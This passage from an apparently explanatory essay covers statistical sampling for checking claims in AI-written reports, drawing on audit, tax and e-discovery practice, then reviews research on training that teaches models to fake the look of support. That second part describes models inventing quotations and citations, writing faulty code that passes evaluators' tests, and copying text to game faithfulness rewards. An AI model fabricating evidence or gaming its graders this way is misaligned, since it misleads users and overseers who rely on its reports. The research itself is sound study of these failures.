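| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

She has to choose the column before she starts. If she plans 59 checks, finds an error and then extends the sample to 93, she gives herself two chances to pass the report, and her confidence falls below 95%.

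If she picks the 59 claims herself and finds no errors, she can conclude much less. She may have chosen figures that were easy to look up, and the other 941 claims could all be wrong. Without further assumptions, she can say only that at most 94.1% of the claims are wrong.

Checking only the 59 most doubtful claims can't show that the rest are at least as good. She would also need to know that the claims she skipped were no riskier than the ones she checked, and she can't learn that without checking some of them.

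Financial auditors use similar reasoning. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, sets out its sampling standard in *AS 2315*. In one example from the standard, an auditor tests whether a company's staff followed a required procedure, such as approving each payment, and can tolerate failures in 5% of cases. If a sample of 60 contains no failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. Two or more failures may make the risk unacceptable. Two failures in 60 is only 3.3%, but if the true rate were 5%, a sample of that size would contain two or fewer failures about 42% of the time.

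The standard requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected. It also allows "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without using a system or a random draw. The calculation above doesn't strictly apply to such a sample, because nobody knows what chance each item had of being selected.

A sample also can't reveal what is missing from the list it came from. *AS 2315* points out that an auditor can't find unrecorded debts by sampling recorded ones, and suggests looking at later payments instead. Similarly, if the market report omits a new competitor, no sample of its claims will show this. The analyst would have to start from something outside the report, such as a list of companies in the market.

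### Why longer reports need more checks

The length of the report doesn't appear in the formula. Fifty-nine clean checks support the same 5% limit for 1,000 claims as for 10,000, and the PCAOB notes that the number of items has virtually no effect on the sample size unless there are very few items. Bańka and Chudziak found that the number of checks has to grow with the document, which is also correct, because they ask whether the document is completely free of errors. The 5% limit applies to the share of claims that are wrong, and 5% of 10,000 claims is 500 errors.

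Their formula is:

chance that a passing document is sound = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Here *p* is the share of all documents that are sound, and *q* is the chance that a flawed one passes. When a document has *n* claims, *f* of them false, and the reviewer checks *b* of the *n* claims at random, *q* is roughly e^(−*bf*/*n*) for long documents. If *n* doubles and *f* stays the same, the reviewer has to check twice as many claims to keep *q* the same.

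To test the formula, Bańka and Chudziak assembled documents from FEVEROUS, a public collection of claims already labeled as supported or not. Half of the documents were sound, and the other half each contained two unsupported claims. Each document got five checks. Among 10-claim documents, flawed ones passed 22% of the time, and 82% of those that passed were sound. Among 80-claim documents, flawed ones passed 88% of the time, and only 53% of those that passed were sound, compared with 50% before any checks. The experiment used the labels in place of real checks, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how errors are spread in real AI reports.

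The decline was much smaller when the number of errors grew with the document's length. With one claim in five unsupported, the share of passing documents that were sound fell only from 82% to 76%. If a model makes mistakes at a steady rate, a report twice as long will have about twice as many, so a handful of checks will be about as likely to find one. The checks become less likely to find a mistake when most of the added claims are safe.

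The stakes determine how sure the reader needs to be. If the reader would lose *L* by using a flawed report and gain *V* by using a sound one, it makes sense to accept a passing report only when the probability that it is sound is at least *L* / (*V* + *L*). A board that would lose four times as much from a flawed report as it would gain from a sound one needs to be at least 80% sure.

Random checks are a poor way to rule out a few serious errors. If only two of the market report's 1,000 claims were false, 100 random checks would miss both 81% of the time. The analyst would need 777 random checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. She would do better to check every claim that could do serious harm if false.

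### Splitting the checks between hedged and unhedged claims

The analyst can combine targeting with random selection by using *stratified sampling*. She sorts the claims into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each one. She can then check a larger share of the riskier group and correct for this in her estimate:

estimated error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of all claims × error rate among its checked claims)

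Of the 1,000 answers with the error rates from *Wrong with Confidence*, 171 are hedged and 829 are unhedged. The error rate is 64.0% for hedged answers and 40.2% for unhedged ones. Someone who checks 50 of each would find about 52 errors, 32 of them in hedged answers. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all the answers gives 0.171 × 64% + 0.829 × 40%, or about 44%, which is the correct overall rate. Without the weighting, the estimate would be 52%.

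The same correction works for a single claim. Each claim has an *inclusion probability*, the known chance that she draws it for checking. It is 50/171 for a hedged answer here and 50/829 for an unhedged one. She divides each error she finds by the claim's inclusion probability and adds up the results:

estimated number of errors = sum over the errors found of (1 ÷ inclusion probability)

An error in a hedged answer counts as 3.42 errors, and one in an unhedged answer counts as 16.58. With 32 errors in hedged answers and 20 in unhedged ones, the estimated total is about 441, close to the true 442. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average however she sets the probabilities, as long as every claim has some chance of being checked. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a single error found in a claim with a 1 in 500 chance of being checked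 would add 500 to the estimate.

Weighting makes the estimate right on average, but it can still be far off in any one sample. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample. For a stratified sample it is

√(sum over groups of *W*² × *e*(1 − *e*) ÷ *n*)

where *W* is the group's share of all claims, *e* its error rate and *n* the number of checks it gets. For 50 checks on each group, this comes to 5.9 percentage points. One hundred checks drawn at random from all the answers find only 44 errors but have a standard error of 5.0 points. The even split loses accuracy because it leaves only 50 checks for the unhedged answers, which make up 83% of the total.

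She could instead give each group checks in proportion to its size, 17 hedged and 83 unhedged. That prevents the sample from containing too many or too few hedged answers by chance, but it reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by only about 3%. The reduction equals

*W*(1 − *W*) × (difference between the groups' error rates)² ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*))

where *W* is the share of answers that are hedged and *p* is the overall error rate. With a difference of 24 points and so few hedged answers, there is little to gain. She could get about the same improvement by doing three more random checks.

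With a stronger signal, splitting the checks evenly can improve the estimate as well as find more errors. In the invented market report, 30% of the 200 hedged claims and 5% of the 800 flat ones are wrong:

| Where the 100 checks go | Errors found, study's rates | Standard error, study's rates | Errors found, invented report | Standard error, invented report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, by lot | 44 | 5.0 points | 10 | 3.0 points |
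| Each group in proportion to its size | 44 | 4.9 points | 10 | 2.8 points |
| 50 hedged and 50 unhedged | 52 | 5.9 points | 17 or 18 | 2.8 points |
| Hedged claims only | 64 | no estimate | 30 | no estimate |

In the invented report, the even split finds 75% more errors than a plain random sample and gives a slightly better estimate. Its flat claims are nearly all correct, so a few dozen checks are enough to measure their error rate fairly well. The analyst won't know in advance which column describes her report, so a cautious plan is to start with a small random sample, see how much the groups differ, and then decide how to divide the remaining checks.

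### Drawing claims in proportion to what is at stake

An auditor usually cares more about how much money is misstated than about how many entries are wrong. In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor in effect draws individual dollars at random and examines the entry each one belongs to, so a $9,000 invoice is nine times as likely to come up as a $1,000 one. According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), this kind of sampling is common in financial auditing, where an entry's recorded value serves as an upper limit on its error.

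The analyst could use her estimates of harm in place of dollar values. Suppose 100 key claims would each cost the company $9,000 if wrong and the other 900 would each cost $1,000, for a total of $1.8 million. If she draws 59 claims at random and finds no errors, up to 50 claims may still be wrong, which would cost $450,000 if they were all key claims. If she instead makes 59 draws in proportion to harm, about half will be key claims, and finding no errors supports a limit of 5% of the total harm, or $90,000. This limit depends on the accuracy of her estimates, and a claim she wrongly considers harmless will almost never be drawn.

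*AS 2315* tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one large enough to exceed the tolerable error by itself. The auditor samples the remaining items and projects the errors found onto all of them, so $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of one item in 20 gives a projection of $60,000. The auditor then adds the errors found in the items examined individually. The analyst can likewise check the most worrying claims, set them aside, and draw a random sample from the rest.

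Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, add an AI system's predictions to this kind of audit. The auditor wants to estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated, to within a chosen margin and with, say, 95% confidence. The AI system has scored each transaction for how badly misstated it is likely to be, but nobody knows how accurate the scores are for this company's books.

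The auditor examines one transaction at a time and updates the range of plausible answers after each. Each possible answer has an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets before every draw that the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor rules out every answer whose gambler reaches $20. Because the 5% limit applies to the whole sequence of bets, the auditor can stop as soon as the range is narrow enough, which the fixed samples of 59 or 93 don't allow.

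Shekhar and colleagues show that the best sampling method would draw each transaction with probability proportional to its value times the fraction misstated. Dividing the misstated amount in any drawn transaction by its probability of selection would then give exactly the total misstatement. The auditor doesn't know those fractions before the audit, so the method uses the AI's scores instead. A $1,000 invoice scored as 50% misstated would be two and a half times as likely to be drawn as a $10,000 invoice scored at 2%.

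This works well if the scores are known to be close to the truth. In the simulations, where the scores were within 10% of the truth, drawing transactions by value and score took fewer audits than drawing them by value alone. Without a known limit on the scores' error, the auditor has to allow for a badly misstated transaction with a very low score, which makes the range of plausible answers much wider.

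For scores of unknown quality, Shekhar and colleagues therefore draw by value alone and use the scores to adjust the estimate afterward. In the hedging example, the analyst expects 17 hedged answers in a random sample of 100. If she draws 22, her sample contains too many risky answers, and she can lower her estimate by about 5% of the 24-point difference in error rates, or 1.2 points. The method uses the audits so far to set the size of these adjustments. If the scores turn out to be unrelated to the errors, the adjustments shrink toward zero.

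Shekhar and colleagues prove that the 95% guarantee holds however bad the scores are, though the auditor gains little or nothing from poor ones. In their main tests, which used simulated accounts, good scores cut the number of audits substantially and weak ones made little difference. For a signal as weak as hedging, the analyst should expect roughly the 3% gain she would get from stratifying.

### How tax authorities combine the two kinds of audit

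The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns because they look risky and others at random, for research. Its Discriminant Function system scores returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed, and the IRS is more likely to select high-scoring returns for ordinary audits. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate total misreporting.

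They treated past research audits as the whole population of taxpayers. Each simulated year from 2006 to 2014, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, learned the results a year later and retrained its model. Their own method, *adaptive bin sampling*, groups returns by predicted payoff, favors the groups with higher payoffs, and draws at random within the chosen group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the program can weight the results by inverse inclusion probability. These are the results over 20 runs:

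| How the program chose returns | Extra tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted payoff | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted payoff, with about 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Adaptive bin sampling found more than three times as much tax as random audits. The errors in its estimates almost canceled out over many runs, but a single estimate could be far off. Its typical error, which combines the average error with the spread, was about 25%, compared with 19% for the method that always chose the audits with the highest expected payoff. The smallest typical error, about 10%, came from including some random audits and using the model to predict the results for unaudited returns.

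Henderson and colleagues still consider model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because they aren't guaranteed to be right on average. An agency can calculate how uncertain an estimate from a weighted random sample is, but it can't tell from its targeted audits how biased a model has become. An analyst who needs only a rough figure for one report might reasonably prefer the mixture.

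The IRS has since moved toward separate samples chosen with the help of AI. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the research sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for the 2001 tax year to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS drew 1,500 of those 4,000 from the whole population, giving every return a chance of selection, and picked the other 2,500 because its models predicted large changes in tax. All else being equal, cutting a random sample from 14,200 to 1,500 triples the standard error.

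Small samples are least reliable for small groups. The IRS research audits used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes, and now include fewer than 500. IRS officials also acknowledged in December 2025 that the research data had low coverage of incomes above $5 million, according to GAO. A sample large enough to estimate an overall error rate can easily be too small to estimate the rate for one kind of claim, such as the 20 or so claims about licensing law in a market report.

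### Learning only from what was checked

Targeted checks also produce a misleading record. Suppose an analyst checks only hedged claims and finds each month that about 30% of them are wrong. She may take this as proof that her method works. The developer then releases a new version of the model that states its guesses flatly, and the share of flat claims that are wrong rises from 5% to 20%. Her records don't show the rise because she checks no flat claims. If she had also checked 20 random flat claims each month, the number of errors she found in them would have risen from about one a month to about four, and she would probably have noticed within two or three months.

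The problem gets worse if she uses her records to train a program that picks claims to check. The program would learn which hedged claims are risky but nothing about unhedged ones. The IRS avoids this by training its Discriminant Function scores only on the random research audits. Henderson and colleagues found, however, that including nonrandom audits improved their predictions.

Henderson and colleagues' simulation suggests that the feedback problem doesn't always hurt the search for errors. The program that always chose the highest predicted payoff found the most tax, although it learned mainly from its own choices. It had started with two years of random audits, and its predictions were so imprecise that it selected a wide variety of returns. They caution that this accidental variety might not be enough in a larger population.

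Even results from random audits go out of date. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the government's projection of $696 billion in tax not paid on time for 2022 draws partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The next update is late. Staff cuts may worsen the shortage of data, since fewer audits give the IRS fewer results for training its models, as officials warned in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers release new AI models far more often than Congress rewrites the tax code, so last year's error rate for a model's claims may be a poor guide to this year's.

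### Sampling the documents that lawyers set aside

American lawyers face a similar choice when they search for evidence. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, and its lawyers often use search terms to decide which of several hundred thousand emails to read. To estimate how many relevant documents the search missed, they can read a random sample of the documents it didn't return, which they call *elusion testing*.

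A patent dispute between the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how to read such a test. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023), Favro had to decide whether Deal Genius should search again. Its lawyers had read 2,397 documents from the discard pile and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. That rate suggests about 530 relevant documents in the full pile of 662,502. A new search combining words about neck fans with the names of two people then found 28 documents, all of which were relevant and none of which had been in the sample.

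Favro took this as a reason to doubt the test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search. The order seems sensible, but the sample hadn't necessarily failed, because a random sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about 90% of the time. With only two relevant documents in the sample, the pile could plausibly have held anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. The sample gave a rough idea of how much was missing, and the targeted search found some of it. An analyst who finds two errors in her random checks of flat claims can likewise look at what the two have in common and search the report for similar claims.

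Sampling only the discard pile misses the mistakes lawyers make in the documents they read. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026), published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and software sets aside the other 4 million unread. In a sample of the unread documents, 2% are relevant, suggesting 80,000 relevant documents among the 4 million. The review therefore seems to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%.

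Samples from the other two piles change the result. They show that 10% of the documents marked relevant aren't, and 40% of those marked irrelevant are, so the review has found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%. The article also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which a sample of the unread pile suggested that a review had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the reviewers had marked it, put the figure at 64%. The article's author works for a company in the field and advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but at least two courts have required samples from all three piles.

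Tax auditors also miss errors. The IRS estimates how much misreporting its examiners fail to detect in the research audits, and GAO reports that including it raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The analyst's results need a similar correction. If her checks catch only 80% of the errors in the claims she examines, 59 clean random checks put the upper limit on the error rate at just over 6%, and she would need 74 clean checks to lower it to 5%. To estimate how many errors she misses, she could ask a colleague to recheck a random sample of the claims she has passed, without telling him her conclusions.

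## How training can give unsupported claims the look of support

An analyst can use random checks to estimate how often hedged and flat claims are wrong in the current report. She can't determine from this whether hedges and footnotes will mean the same thing next year, when a newly trained model writes the report. If the people or programs that grade a model's answers prefer answers that look well supported, training may teach the model to make claims look supported even when they aren't. *Mimicry* is when unsupported claims take on the surface features of supported ones. The term comes from biology, where a stingless hoverfly has the stripes of a wasp without intending to fool anyone.

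The argument that training causes mimicry has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Graders give higher scores to answers that look supported.
2. The look of support is cheaper to produce than the support.
3. Most claims go unchecked.
4. Training therefore spreads the look faster than the support.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions from memory. It can cite a real source for 60 of them and does so for 50. For the other 40, it has no real source to cite, but it invents one for 5. So 50 of its 55 citations are real, or 91%. Its developer then rewards every answer that has a citation, without checking any. After enough training, the model cites a source in all 100 answers. More answers now have a real source, 60 instead of 50, but the other 40 have invented ones, so only 60% of the citations are real.

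### Whether graders reward the look of support

Ordinary users seem to favor answers with more citations, even when the cited pages are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on a website where people ask a question and choose between answers from two anonymous models that can search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, software also judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones (0.273 against 0.285, where 0 means no association).

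These are only correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. But Ding and colleagues found in an experiment that even random links made people trust answers more. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) also cites earlier research in which fake references swayed both human and AI judges.

Experts may have different preferences about citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions. The researchers were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an answer for each standard deviation of extra citations it had over its rival, and 1.8 points more likely for each standard deviation of extra variety in its sources. They could open the sources, which may explain why having more citations didn't impress them.

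The four AI judges in the study couldn't open any of the cited sources. All of them preferred varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, by 5 to 7.5 points. They differed on the number of citations. A judge built specifically to score answers during training marked down answers with many citations by 12.8 points, while two others showed no clear preference.

The first premise therefore depends on who does the grading. Training on casual users' votes may reward padding with footnotes, while training on researchers' choices may discourage it. But graders can also see how varied the sources are without opening them, so a model could meet researchers' preference for varied sources by attributing its unsupported claims to more publications.

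### Whether the look is cheap and usually goes unchecked

A model can delete "probably", change "grew" to "grew 4.2%" or add a footnote without having any evidence. Supporting the claim takes more work, because the model has to find a suitable source and read it correctly. The extra work is small when the first page it opens answers the question, and large when the evidence is obscure or doesn't exist. Search tools make it easier to find a real page, but the tests of AI research tools showed that the page often doesn't support the claim. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also found that how often a chatbot cited sources didn't predict how accurate its answers were.

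There is plenty of evidence that readers rarely check sources. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT's users checked references the most, but they clicked only about 12% of the time. Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People who saw an AI summary clicked a source link inside it about 1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Professionals aren't much more careful. In a survey reported in *GhostCite*, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 39 of 94 authors said they copied citation entries without checking them.

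However, these figures are for readers, and the third premise is that graders don't check sources. A reader who ignores a footnote affects training only if the developer uses her ratings. A developer can also pay graders to open every source, or run a program that compares each claim with the cited page. The premise may therefore be true of only some models' training.

### Three routes to mimicry

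Mimicry could come about in several ways, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others:

- *Raters' tastes.* Raters prefer answers that look supported, and preference tuning teaches the model to write such answers.
- *Training on a checking rule.* The developer trains directly on the results of a rule, such as "lose a point for every sentence that the checking program rejects". The model learns whatever satisfies the rule, including methods its author didn't foresee.
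- *Deliberate deception.* The model has some internal representation of the fact that a claim lacks support, and presents the claim as supported in order to win approval.

The first route works for harmless preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) collected people's views on which of 6,000 sentences needed a citation and trained models on those views. The models' citations then matched people's preferences more closely. It is harder to show that the same process makes citations, or other signs of support, more common on claims that have no real support.

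### An early experiment with human evaluators

The best-known attempt is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a model on raters' preferences. The researchers gave a small Llama model two-choice questions about long stories and had it argue for the answer it chose. They then trained it in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general votes on chatbot answers.

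Wen and colleagues trained a second model to write computer programs. They counted a program as correct, and rewarded the model for it, if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because their evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 freelancers for the stories and 10 students for the programs. They had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved many more of their mistakes:

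| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general votes on chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Both versions of the story model made up evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. On a question about free access to research papers, the untrained version argued loosely for the wrong answer. The trained version supported the same answer with invented quotations full of dollar figures, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed it was right. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and could still pass every test the evaluators thought of.

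Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The reward models never saw the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The language model saw such a short extract that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from it, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to persuade.

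Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model. They used a newer Llama model, gave it the full story and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but gave it only part of each story again, the model learned little, though the reward hacking didn't come back. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two setups.

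The original figures are therefore poor evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people. They may still be relevant to training in which the grader can't see the evidence. A rater who scores a footnoted answer without opening the footnotes is much like a reward model that never saw the story. But the failed rerun suggests that even then the effect may depend on the model and the details of training.

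### Fake citations before and after post-training

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the idea on citations and registered the hypotheses before querying any model. The study uses 900 questions, divided equally among American federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third ask about well-known works, a third about real but obscure ones, and a third about things for which no correct citation exists.

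Twelve versions of open models answered from memory, without searching. They came from three families, each with a base model and three later stages of post-training. Every version answered each question four times:

- with no further instruction
- with a request for at least two academic citations
- with a note that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation
- with a request for an answer as long as the one with citations, but no mention of sources

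This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Software looked up each citation in databases, and an AI judge with web access examined the citations that the databases didn't confirm and some that they did.

Invented citations became much more common with post-training. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. This is partly because base models hardly cite at all. One base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for its final version.

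Most of the increase came with instruction tuning, in which nobody scores the model's own answers, so a reward can't have directly caused that part of the increase. The model may have learned what a well-sourced answer looks like from examples written by people who had the sources.

Asking for citations had a large effect on post-trained models. Naboulsi later added three more versions, including a base model from a fourth family, and repeated the analysis:

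| Models | Answers with an invented citation, no instruction | Answers with an invented citation, citations requested | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, original twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base, all fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, all fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The gap between the two changes was 47.8 percentage points for the original twelve models and 41.5 for all fifteen. It shrank because the added Qwen base model behaved like a post-trained one, with its rate rising from 47.8% to 71.7%. Length doesn't explain the effect, because post-trained models invented citations about 28 points more often when asked for sources than when asked only for a longer answer.

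Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that scores answers using only surface features of their citations: their number, whether they are formatted correctly, and whether the authors and journals look plausible. It preferred the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs from a held-out model family. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, with almost all of those pairs tied. Its preference therefore depended mainly on the number of citations and little on how convincing they looked. No human raters compared the answers, so the 86% doesn't show what real graders reward.

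These results fit the mimicry argument, but there are three reasons to hold back, and each is about as important as the findings.

Naboulsi's main prediction failed. If models invent citations because training rewards it, post-training should increase invention fastest where the reward is greatest, which Naboulsi took to be on questions with real but obscure sources. On the original twelve versions, the increase on those questions was not significantly different from the increase on well-known works. That test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The test on fifteen versions had an 83% chance, and it estimated a slightly smaller increase for obscure sources than for well-known works.

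Another explanation is that the models may just have been following instructions. Post-training teaches a model to do what users ask, so if a user asks for two citations and the model can't look anything up, it will probably write two citations, even if no grader rewarded fake ones. The models cited in only 32% of answers when told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, compared with 68% without that instruction, which fits this explanation. To tell whether the cause was instruction-following or reward hacking, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether the number of fake citations changes. Naboulsi didn't do this, and concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven.

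Finally, one person, Naboulsi, supplied all the human labels used to test the AI judge. In a sample of 150 citations, the checking process caught 78% of those Naboulsi considered fabricated, and Naboulsi agreed with 78% of its "fabricated" verdicts. Nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with Naboulsi or with the checking process. The judge also became more likely to label citations "fabricated" partway through the work, for unknown reasons. Such errors probably matter less for the comparison between base and post-trained models, where the difference is very large, than for a figure like 56.7%.

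The study also covers only modest-sized open models working without search. Its judge never identified a real work cited for a claim that doesn't appear in it, and this kind of miscitation is the more common failure in AI research tools.

Neither Naboulsi nor Wen and colleagues tested for deliberate deception. Naboulsi did find that a simple classifier could use one small model's internal activity to distinguish the model's invented citations from its real ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. That activity evidently contains information about which citations are fake, but this doesn't show that the model knows they are fake or uses the information when it writes. A similar classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than guessing on the citations.

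### Rewards for accuracy that models satisfy by copying

If graders cause trouble by not checking claims, an obvious fix is to train models on the results of checks. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer questions from a set of passages. The usual *faithfulness* reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checking program marks as supported by the passages. Because this experiment changed the reward, it can show cause and effect in a way Naboulsi's couldn't.

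The easiest way to write a supported sentence is to copy one. When people labeled sentences in one collection, they found no support for 12.2% of those that models had written themselves, but for only 1.9% of copied ones. The reward works out as

reward = *s* + *c* × (*k* − *s*)

where *s* is the share of the model's own sentences that have support, *k* the share of copied sentences that do, and *c* the share of sentences that are copies. At the rates above, raising *c* from 40% to 70% lifts the reward from about 92% to 95%, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

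Pham and colleagues trained a Qwen model on this reward, alone and with two common safeguards. One penalizes the model for drifting away from its original behavior, and the other penalizes copying:

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Match with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
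| With penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model wrote almost nothing of its own and mostly copied. The penalty for copying stopped this, but the model then refused nearly two-thirds of the questions and filled its answers with sentences that needed no evidence, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

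Rewards for *factuality*, meaning truth in general and not just agreement with given passages, can have a similar problem. Pham and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models give shorter and less detailed answers when they are rewarded for the share of their statements that are correct. An answer consisting of one correct statement scores 100%, while an answer with 19 correct statements out of 20 scores 95%.

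Copying sentences from sources is reward hacking, but it isn't quite mimicry, because the copied sentences do have support. Across the models and question collections in the study, training on faithfulness usually made the models' own sentences more reliable too. The mimicry argument is therefore weaker when a grader compares claims with their sources. But the answers may be incomplete or rely on poor sources. For example, a model trained this way might write a market report by copying sentences from suppliers' brochures. Every claim would match its source, but the report could still leave out important facts.

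### Companies that write for machines

People also change their wording when they learn what a checking rule looks for. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies the reports that American public companies file with their regulator. Machines downloaded these filings about 360,000 times in 2003 and about 165 million times in 2016, largely so that investors' software could analyze them.

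In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that sound negative in a financial report, and it became a standard tool for software that analyzes these reports. Cao and colleagues compared companies whose filings were often downloaded by machines with companies whose filings rarely were. Up to 2010, the two groups' use of the listed words, relative to words on an older Harvard list of negative terms, followed the same trend. After 2011, the companies with many machine downloads cut back on the newly listed words but not on the words on the Harvard list, which suggests that they were responding to the new list rather than adopting a more positive tone overall.

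The change was stronger among companies that needed to raise money and weaker among those at greater risk of lawsuits. Some companies evidently held back because misleading investors could be expensive. A language model has no similar deterrent unless its training penalizes it for misleading people. Training can also shift a model's wording toward whatever scores well, even if the model is never shown the list or told the rule. The comparison is imperfect, because avoiding a negative word isn't the same as making a false claim. But an investor who judged companies by the listed words would have had a less reliable signal after 2011 than before.

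### How much the analyst would lose if hedges disappeared

None of these studies measured how post-training changes hedges on right and wrong answers, so the following calculation is hypothetical. At the rates that Sadi and colleagues found, 1,000 answers would include 442 wrong ones, 109 of them hedged, and 558 right ones, 62 of them hedged. Suppose training removes half the hedges from wrong answers and none from right ones, without changing whether any answer is correct. About 55 wrong answers and 62 right ones would still be hedged. An analyst who checks 100 hedged answers would then find about 47 errors, down from 64 before the training. She would find about 44 by picking answers at random, so targeting hedged answers would have lost nearly all its benefit.

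| Hedges lost from wrong answers | Answers that still have a hedge | Share of those that are wrong | Errors found in 100 checks, hedged answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 64% | 64 |
| A quarter | 144 | 57% | 57 |
| Half | 117 | 47% | 47 |
| Three-quarters | 89 | 31% | 32 |

Once about 55% of the hedges on wrong answers have disappeared, hedges are useless for choosing what to check, because right and wrong answers contain them equally often. If more disappear, hedged answers are more likely to be right than unhedged ones, and the analyst would do better to pick answers at random than to keep following her old rule. Adding hedges to right answers can also make hedges less useful. If the number on right answers doubled while the number on wrong answers stayed the same, hedged answers would again be wrong 47% of the time.

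A general decline in hedging would matter much less. If half of all hedges disappeared, equally from right and wrong answers, the remaining hedged answers would still be wrong 64% of the time. There would be only about 86 of them, so the analyst would spend her last 14 checks on unhedged answers and find about 61 errors overall.

The effect therefore depends on how training removes hedges. Raters who dislike hedges and can't tell which answers are wrong would probably discourage them about equally on right and wrong answers. The analyst would see fewer hedges, but each would be as good a sign of error as before. Training on her own results is more dangerous. If she checks only hedged claims and the developer penalizes the model for each error she finds, training would tend to remove hedges from wrong claims and leave those on right ones.

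## Audit rules when the claimant adapts to them

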